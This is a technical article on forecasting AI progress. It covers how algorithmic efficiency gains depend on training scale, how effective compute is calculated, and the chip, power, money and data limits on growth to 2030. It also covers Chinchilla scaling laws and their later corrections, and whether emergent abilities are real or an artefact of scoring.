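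They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because it depends on the text, which was one of the things they varied. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that at $10^{19}$ operations, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over six years and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of separate recipe and data effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a good data set helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one. If the gains multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

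Other evidence suggests that something besides published model design matters a lot. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three older model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gopher, from 2021, matches the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute, and no algorithm in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about how much data matters. They cite a comparison of training sets, at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, in which most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the creators of one newer set claimed a tenfold gain.

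A run of $10^{19}$ operations is ten million times smaller than one of $10^{26}$, and Patel and Han give good reasons to think the best balance between data quality and quantity shifts toward quantity as runs grow. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text crowds out useful material. A large model has spare capacity and may do better on more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger, less filtered set.

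Better model design probably matters more in large training runs than their experiment could detect. Much of the research on model design went into making large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Those problems hardly arise at $10^{19}$ operations, so the experiment shows almost no benefit from solving them. The 12-to-3.7 split is good evidence about small models trained on public recipes, but weak evidence about how much OpenAI or Anthropic gained from either source.

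### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small transformer (the design behind current language models) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain over an LSTM, the leading language design before the transformer, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Even with generous allowances for what they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

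They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got better, from 7.9-fold at a loss threshold of 3.4 to 29-fold at a threshold of 2.5, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove.

This happens whenever the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose the removable loss falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one (here $a$ and $b$ are just constants), with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

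$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The exponent is positive, so the gain grows with $C$ even without new algorithms. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal slopes when they compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any scale.

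At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the level they use for 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7, again with most of the benefit at large scale. Everything else they count contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times higher, a difference that better data, better tokenizers or an error in the extrapolation could explain.

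The extrapolation is long, and its result depends mostly on the slope of the LSTM curve. The two large changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, but nobody has trained an LSTM at 2023 scale to check the extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the ones in the study.

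The same inventions over the same eleven years give different yearly efficiency gains at different compute scales, so a yearly rate has a definite value only for a stated scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain is about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. At the compute levels of 2023, it is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Both rates are correct, the first for a small laboratory and the second for a large one.

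The measured rate of algorithmic efficiency growth also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how the same ambiguity could affect a company's own measurements. In his example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with $10^{25}$ operations and its best model of 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take $10^{26}$ operations, so the efficiency gain looks 3.3-fold. But if the company runs the 2026 methods at the old scale of $10^{25}$, the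 2025 methods could match the result with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, which is only a 2.5-fold gain. The rest of the apparent gain comes from using the new methods on a larger run.

Davidson asks whether AI that automates software research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He thinks scale-dependence weakens the case for this only slightly, because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. That reasoning seems sound for a company comparing its own consecutive models, but less so for outsiders' estimates, which often span a decade.

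Scale-dependence makes jumps harder to foresee, because a technique that greatly improves a large training run can look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. The developer may not know how valuable the technique is either until it does the large run.

### The arithmetic of effective compute

Growth in effective compute equals growth in training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so an error in the efficiency estimate causes a proportional error in the estimate of effective compute.

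| Growth in training compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1× (lowest value in Ho and colleagues) | 5× | 25× |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 225× |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 900× |
| 5× | 50× (highest value in Ho and colleagues) | 250× | 62,500× |

After two years, the threefold and sixfold assumptions differ by a factor of four. This has a modest effect on forecast capability, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. With the $k$ of 0.168 from Ho and colleagues, a factor of four corresponds to 0.23 units of capability, or about five months of progress at the frontier's average rate. The outer rows of the table differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years, which is too wide a range for any sensible forecast to span.

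The same arithmetic shows roughly how large a step must be to stand out. At 30-fold a year, effective compute rises about 1.9-fold in 67 days, the recent average time between one leading OpenAI model and its replacement. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold. A company that adopted them all in one model would gain roughly four months of ordinary growth at once, on top of the usual increase. Outsiders would see no sign of it, since the chips and the length of the run could be the same as before.

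Multiplying the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency is safe only while both rates stay as they were when measured. In Davidson's example, effective compute grows tenfold in a year because a company uses three times as many operations and efficiency improves 3.3-fold. If the company stops adding compute, efficiency improves only 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 2.5-fold rather than the 3.3-fold that the original rates would imply.

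### Limits on growth to 2030

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the training compute of the largest models would grow about 1,000-fold by 2030. That is about fourfold growth a year, a little slower than the recent trend. Epoch examined chips, power, money and data, and found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030.

The trend looks hardest to sustain in chip supply. Epoch AI estimated that installed computing capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, much more slowly than the largest training runs. The runs could grow faster than capacity because each used only about 2.5% of it while under way. After five years at these rates, capacity would be 64 times larger and the largest run 1,000 times larger, so a run of the same length would use 39% of all the AI chips in the world. If the largest run grew fivefold a year instead, it would need 121%, which is impossible.

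If installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in chip sales, the shares fall slightly, to 26% and 80%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Even at 26%, one company would be using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run than all three then held for every purpose. Developers can raise the limit by training for longer. And if the runs of 2025 were really four times smaller than Epoch AI supposed, fivefold growth could continue for almost two more years before reaching the limit.

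Individual sites are growing faster than the total. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity. The seven-month trend would require a fourfold increase by then, so the largest site will fall below the trend unless a bigger one opens first.

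A training run on the scale Epoch AI expects for 2030 would need gigawatts of power, approaching the average demand of a large city. Frontier AI's power demand grows about 2.1-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI expects developers to spread large workloads over several data centres, which eases demand on any one part of the grid. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so forecasters have some advance notice of this limit.

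The chips for such a run would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI considered that plausible in 2025 because the laboratories' revenues were tripling every year and AI that automates a significant share of work would be worth far more than that. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, Epoch AI lists investors' mood among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

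Text is harder to manufacture than chips. If a developer keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed, tokens and parameters must both grow with the square root of compute, so 1,000 times the compute needs 32 times the text. Starting from Nesov's revised estimate of 27 trillion tokens for Opus 4, that would be about 850 trillion. Data sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, faster than the square-root rule requires. One reason is that developers train models on far more text than would make the best use of the training compute, up to 100 times more according to Patel and Han, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

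Epoch AI expected public text and other data, such as images and video, to suffice for at least a few more years, but expected good human writing to become scarce before 2030. The main way round the shortage is synthetic data, which models write themselves. Training for reasoning already works partly like this, since the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Generating such data takes compute, so developers can respond to a shortage of text by buying more compute.

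Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much synthetic data can improve pretraining, and Patel and Han didn't test it. They point out that if its benefits are limited, the largest source of gains in their experiment will run out, because a developer can only clean a fixed stock of text so many times. They have no particular reason to expect this, and the base models of both OpenAI and Anthropic improved faster in 2026 than in the years before. They also mention an argument by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress on data quality might speed up, because choosing better data mostly involves training many small models and comparing them, which automated researchers could do well.

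If compute growth slows, efficiency gains will probably slow too. A forecaster who cuts annual compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold but leaves efficiency gains at sixfold predicts 15-fold annual growth in effective compute instead of 30-fold. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues indicates that 15-fold is too high, because part of the sixfold gain came from applying existing methods to ever larger training runs.

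## Predicting a model's loss from its training compute

Developers can forecast a planned model's loss with useful accuracy if they build it the same way as the smaller models used to make the forecast. The forecast helps them choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance, which they have to do because they can usually afford only one attempt at their largest training run.

### Fitting a scaling law

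The developer first fixes the model design, the training text, the tokenizer, and rules for the settings that change with model size, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). It then trains a series of small models of increasing size, records the final loss of each, fits a curve of loss against compute, and extends the curve to the compute of the planned run.

The most widely used curve comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the losses with the formula

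$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

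The approximation $C \approx 6ND$ from the previous section relates training compute to the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$. Hoffmann and colleagues checked it against a full count of operations for six model sizes, and the full count ranged from 1% lower to 10% higher than the approximation.

A program finds the five constants by adjusting them to shrink the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses across all runs. The penalty grows slowly for large differences, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. The search can stop at constants that fit better than nearby values but aren't the best overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

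A useful ladder includes some badly proportioned models, such as Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which has 6.7 billion parameters and only about one training token for each. For a fixed amount of compute, a model that is too large trains on too little text, while one that is too small can't make good use of its text. The loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases, and the size with the lowest loss is the best for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues mapped this curve for nine compute budgets, the largest of which was $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

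### A worked example

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For this model the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

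The run takes about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between model size and data, increases each by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The last two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86.

Ten times the compute reduces the total loss by less than 4% because most of the loss is the floor, which no model can remove. The part above the floor falls from 0.247 to 0.175, or by 29%.

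Loss is also an average over single tokens, and small advantages multiply over a long text. A loss that is 0.072 lower means the model gives the correct next token about 7% more probability on average (a geometric average). The correct text of a 100-token passage then becomes about 1,350 times more probable.

A drop in loss of this size can raise test scores by several percentage points, as a comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher shows. DeepMind had trained Gopher earlier with about the same compute, using 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%, and Chinchilla scored higher in 51 of the subjects. Ten times the compute should lower the loss by slightly more than the difference between these two models.

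### Model size or more text

The same formula also tells a developer how to divide its compute. Since $6ND$ is fixed, any increase in size has to come out of the training text. The loss is lowest where shifting a little compute from one to the other makes no difference, which is where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The best model size therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha = \beta$, both grow with the square root of compute.

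In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published an earlier scaling law that led to very different recommendations. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, it implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this recommendation. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty.

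Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and took the losses for shorter training from partway through long runs, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than short runs with their own schedules would have produced. This made training on less text look less effective than it is and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Later researchers also traced the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters and tuned the smallest models.

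Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation against the older law's by training two models with $10^{21}$ operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the older law recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to the size they recommended. The smaller model had the lower loss. By their formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions could have matched Gopher's loss using about 30% of Gopher's compute.

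### Errors in the 2022 fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula's constants and couldn't. Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't released their data, so Besiroglu's team recovered data on 240 training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Their fit raised the floor $E$ to 1.82 and the data exponent $\beta$ to 0.366, with $\alpha = 0.348$, $A = 482$ and $B = 2085$.

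Two mistakes caused the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper. Because $D$ is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run in the ladder. Without rounding, the worked example gives 1.92 instead of 1.94. They had also averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. They later confirmed this.

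The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

| Model | Loss from the published constants | Loss from the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
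| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| A thousand times Chinchilla's compute | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.95 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions diverge as compute increases. With 85 times Chinchilla's compute, or $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the published constants give a loss of 1.82. According to the refit, loss can't get that low at any scale. Developers now do training runs of about this size. The standard error on the refit's loss floor is 0.03, which is too small to explain the difference between the fits.

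They also disagree about small models with very long training. The fourth row has the proportions of Meta's LLaMA 3 8B. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists that model at about 1,875 tokens per parameter and points out that twenty is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, which leaves out the later cost of running the model.

The correction strengthened the practical advice on how many training tokens to use per parameter. The original constants imply a ratio of about 70, which contradicts the other two methods in the same paper and the design of Chinchilla. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with all three. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also judged this ratio fairly robust to the known discrepancies. The recommended ratio is therefore more dependable than the predicted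 losses.

### Forecasts made before the result was known

The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. It also forecast some of GPT-4's coding scores. The report doesn't give GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

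Marin, an open research project, published its forecast in advance. Its *About Delphi* describes a ladder of models that starts at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A scaling law fitted to the smaller models predicted the final loss of a run of $10^{23}$ operations, with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and needed a three-hundredth of the large run's compute. That error is small. On a loss of about 2, it amounts to 0.004, which by the 2022 formula is the improvement a model of this size would get from roughly a tenth more compute.

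The project later tried the same with a mixture-of-experts model that has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the launch. The finished model did better than that, so the forecast was too high.

Most scaling laws predict loss less accurately than Marin's. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models. Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the study, *Scaling Laws Unveiled*, gives 4% as the best error that researchers typically achieve. On Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, a 4% error is 0.078, slightly more than the reduction in loss from ten times the compute. A developer can still choose between very different designs with an error of that size, but can't predict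 how much better the next model will be. Marin probably did so much better because one team controlled the whole ladder and built it for this purpose.

Choshen and colleagues found that predictions improve when the fit includes losses from partway through each run, and when the small models are close in size to the target. (Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by using intermediate losses differently, as substitutes for the final losses of shorter runs.) Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with noticeably different losses, so several small models are sometimes more useful than one larger one.

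### Curves that fit equally well

A good fit to the ladder doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to four published ladders, including Marin's, in the usual way. They then searched for other sets of constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

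Some of this came from poor searching, since the usual procedure hadn't found the best constants on any of the four ladders. But better searching doesn't eliminate it. On an artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both provably within 1% of the best possible fit but implied compute requirements that differed by a factor of 75.

These factors matter less for a forecast of loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat at that scale. With the constants published in 2022, a fourteenfold increase from 300 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only 0.03, or about 2%. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore correspond to an error of a factor of ten or more in the compute needed to reach it. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are ratios of compute, so they are subject to the larger error.

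In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain the source of this ambiguity. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, some small enough to train in under an hour on a single chip. In models this small, the loss is still falling quickly, so these runs provide little information about the floor it eventually approaches, which makes up most of the predicted loss in a distant forecast. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely.

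At shorter range, the laws correctly predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times larger than any used in the fit. This took much more tuning than researchers usually do. With four combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million. An untuned small model has an unnecessarily high loss, which distorts the slope of the curve.

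All this tuning is feasible because compute grows with the square of model size if data grows in proportion to size. One run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. But small runs can't fully replace large ones. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of Marin's models, lets readers remove the largest runs from a ladder and see the predictions get worse until the fit fails.

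The form of the curve matters most when runs are scarce. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2022 formula with a version that adds an exponent to let the effects of model size and data interact. The two had similar errors far beyond the data when fitted to a full grid of runs, but the older formula's error was about six times larger when they were fitted to a sparser selection from the same grid.

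### Changing the recipe

A scaling law describes one recipe, and the formula has no term for several things that developers often change.

One of these is repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model on less than one pass through their text, so each token in $D$ was new. A token the model has already seen several times lowers the loss less than a new one. The formula also implies that a larger model always does better on the same text, but in practice a model that is very large for its data can memorise it and get worse on new text. Both problems will matter more as good human writing becomes scarce, because developers will have to extrapolate from runs on new text to runs on repeated text.

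Changing the training text also shifts the loss curve, although the recommended split of compute between model size and data holds up fairly well. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on filtered web pages and on computer code, the optimal model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.50}$ for web pages and $C^{0.53}$ for code. The losses on the two datasets aren't comparable, since code is more predictable than prose. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better text.

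Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the layers that keep signals at a steady scale. Pre-norm, the version now in general use, did better at every size where the forecasts were reliable. The fitted curves predict that the older version will eventually overtake it if each design has its own loss floor, but that pre-norm will stay ahead if both share one. The small runs can't show which assumption is right.

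Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns the shape of training curves from examples and forecasts task scores instead of loss. They trained it on 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 data sets. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual formula for turning loss into scores had an error of 3.6 points, even though they gave it the true future losses.

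The fixed formulas' error was about four times as large on model families unlike those used for fitting as on familiar ones. The network did better than the formulas on the unfamiliar families too, so some regularities seem to carry over between training recipes. But it was tested only on models with at most 12 billion parameters, and it needs data from the first part of a run to forecast the rest, so it can't make a forecast before training begins.

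A developer with a new recipe can train a new ladder of small models before it commits to the large run, so it may expect an unusually low loss months before release, unless the improvement appears only at large scale. Outsiders have to forecast from the old recipe. In 2021, a forecaster with a perfect curve of loss against compute for models built like Gopher would have expected another run with the same compute to end at a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla used that much compute and reached a lower loss. DeepMind would have needed considerably more compute to match it with Gopher's ratio of parameters to training data.

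## Why abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly

A developer can forecast a model's loss to within a fraction of a percent and still not know what the model will be able to do. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on some tasks stay no better than guessing across a long series of increasingly large models and then rise steeply. Researchers disagree about whether these rises are real changes in the models or a result of how the tasks are scored.

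### Abilities that small models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

One of the tasks was arithmetic: adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google's LaMDA models improved only at about $10^{23}$.

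In another task, Word in Context, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, which took around $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. GPT-3's creators had suspected that its design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which kept the usual one-directional design, beat chance once Google scaled its training to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

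These thresholds also depend on the training recipe. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though they were larger and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

### All-or-nothing scoring

An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if every digit is right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules like this can make steady improvement look like a jump, and that many reported emergent abilities arose this way.

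Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer has $m$ tokens. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

$$p^m = e^{-m\ell}$$

where $\ell = -\ln p$ is the loss on each token. The length of the answer multiplies the loss in the exponent, so a small fall in loss can cause a large rise in accuracy.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens in 30 | 5-token answer all right | 30-token answer all right | 300-token answer all right |
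|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 59% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 86% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.97 to 0.99, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of about three each time. If errors are independent, accuracy on a whole 30-token answer rises from 4% to 40% to 74%, which looks on a chart like an ability appearing suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't really independent, but the curves this assumption produces closely resemble the published ones.

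Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 gets a 30-token answer right about once in 800 tries, so it would score zero on a 100-question test almost nine times in ten. Large gaps between model sizes also exaggerate it. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a gradual rise between those two would have looked like a single step.

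Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when they scored by exact match, but smoothly when they scored the same answers by the number of corrections needed. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

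"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the model rates the correct option most probable. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules. A more direct test rescored LaMDA's results on tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns. Chance may explain some of the other cases, since BIG-Bench has almost 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family in which a jump could appear.

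Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the reconstructions with error below a fixed cutoff, the count for some cutoffs stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on one character at a time, but abruptly when they had to get a whole sequence right.

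These experiments prove that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### What a change of metric leaves unexplained

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One practical objection is that users often care about the all-or-nothing outcome, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Forecasters of dangerous abilities likewise want to know when a model will complete the whole task. A smoother metric helps them only if they can convert it into a success rate on the whole task.

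Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores hadn't improved. But they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting scores against loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on twelve tasks, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions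 called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The Brier score started improving earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving the four options equal probability. The early improvement probably came from spreading probability more evenly over the options. This weakens the LaMDA test, because a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting better at the task.

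The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because Du and colleagues didn't try smooth metrics on it. A single mistake in a long calculation usually makes the final answer wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain that threshold.

It is also unclear what changes in a model at a loss of 2.2. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. But models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions matters more.

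*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea of loss thresholds with an artificial prediction task. Larger models acquired the tested abilities after fewer training examples, but models of nearly every size acquired them at about the same loss.

A forecaster who knows a loss threshold can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it. The lower the threshold, the less precise the estimate, because the loss curve flattens as compute grows. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and the best split of compute between model size and data, an error of 0.02 in a threshold of 2.2 changes the required compute by about 30%. The same error in a threshold of 1.8 changes it roughly threefold. To locate the threshold, the forecaster also needs models that have already passed it and share the planned model's tokenizer and training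 text.

### Abrupt changes during training

Some transitions happen within a single training run, with no change in the model's size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half the entries of a table for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The model got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps, which it could do by memorising them. It barely generalised to the other half until step 100,000, and became nearly perfect on it only at close to a million steps. A researcher who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the model could only memorise.

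This delayed generalisation depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of arithmetic data where Power and colleagues had found it. Large language models also seldom fit all their training text, so they rarely reach the stage where Power's model had fit its training data but did not yet generalise. Du and colleagues note that these models might still fit particular patterns, such as addition, long before the rest.

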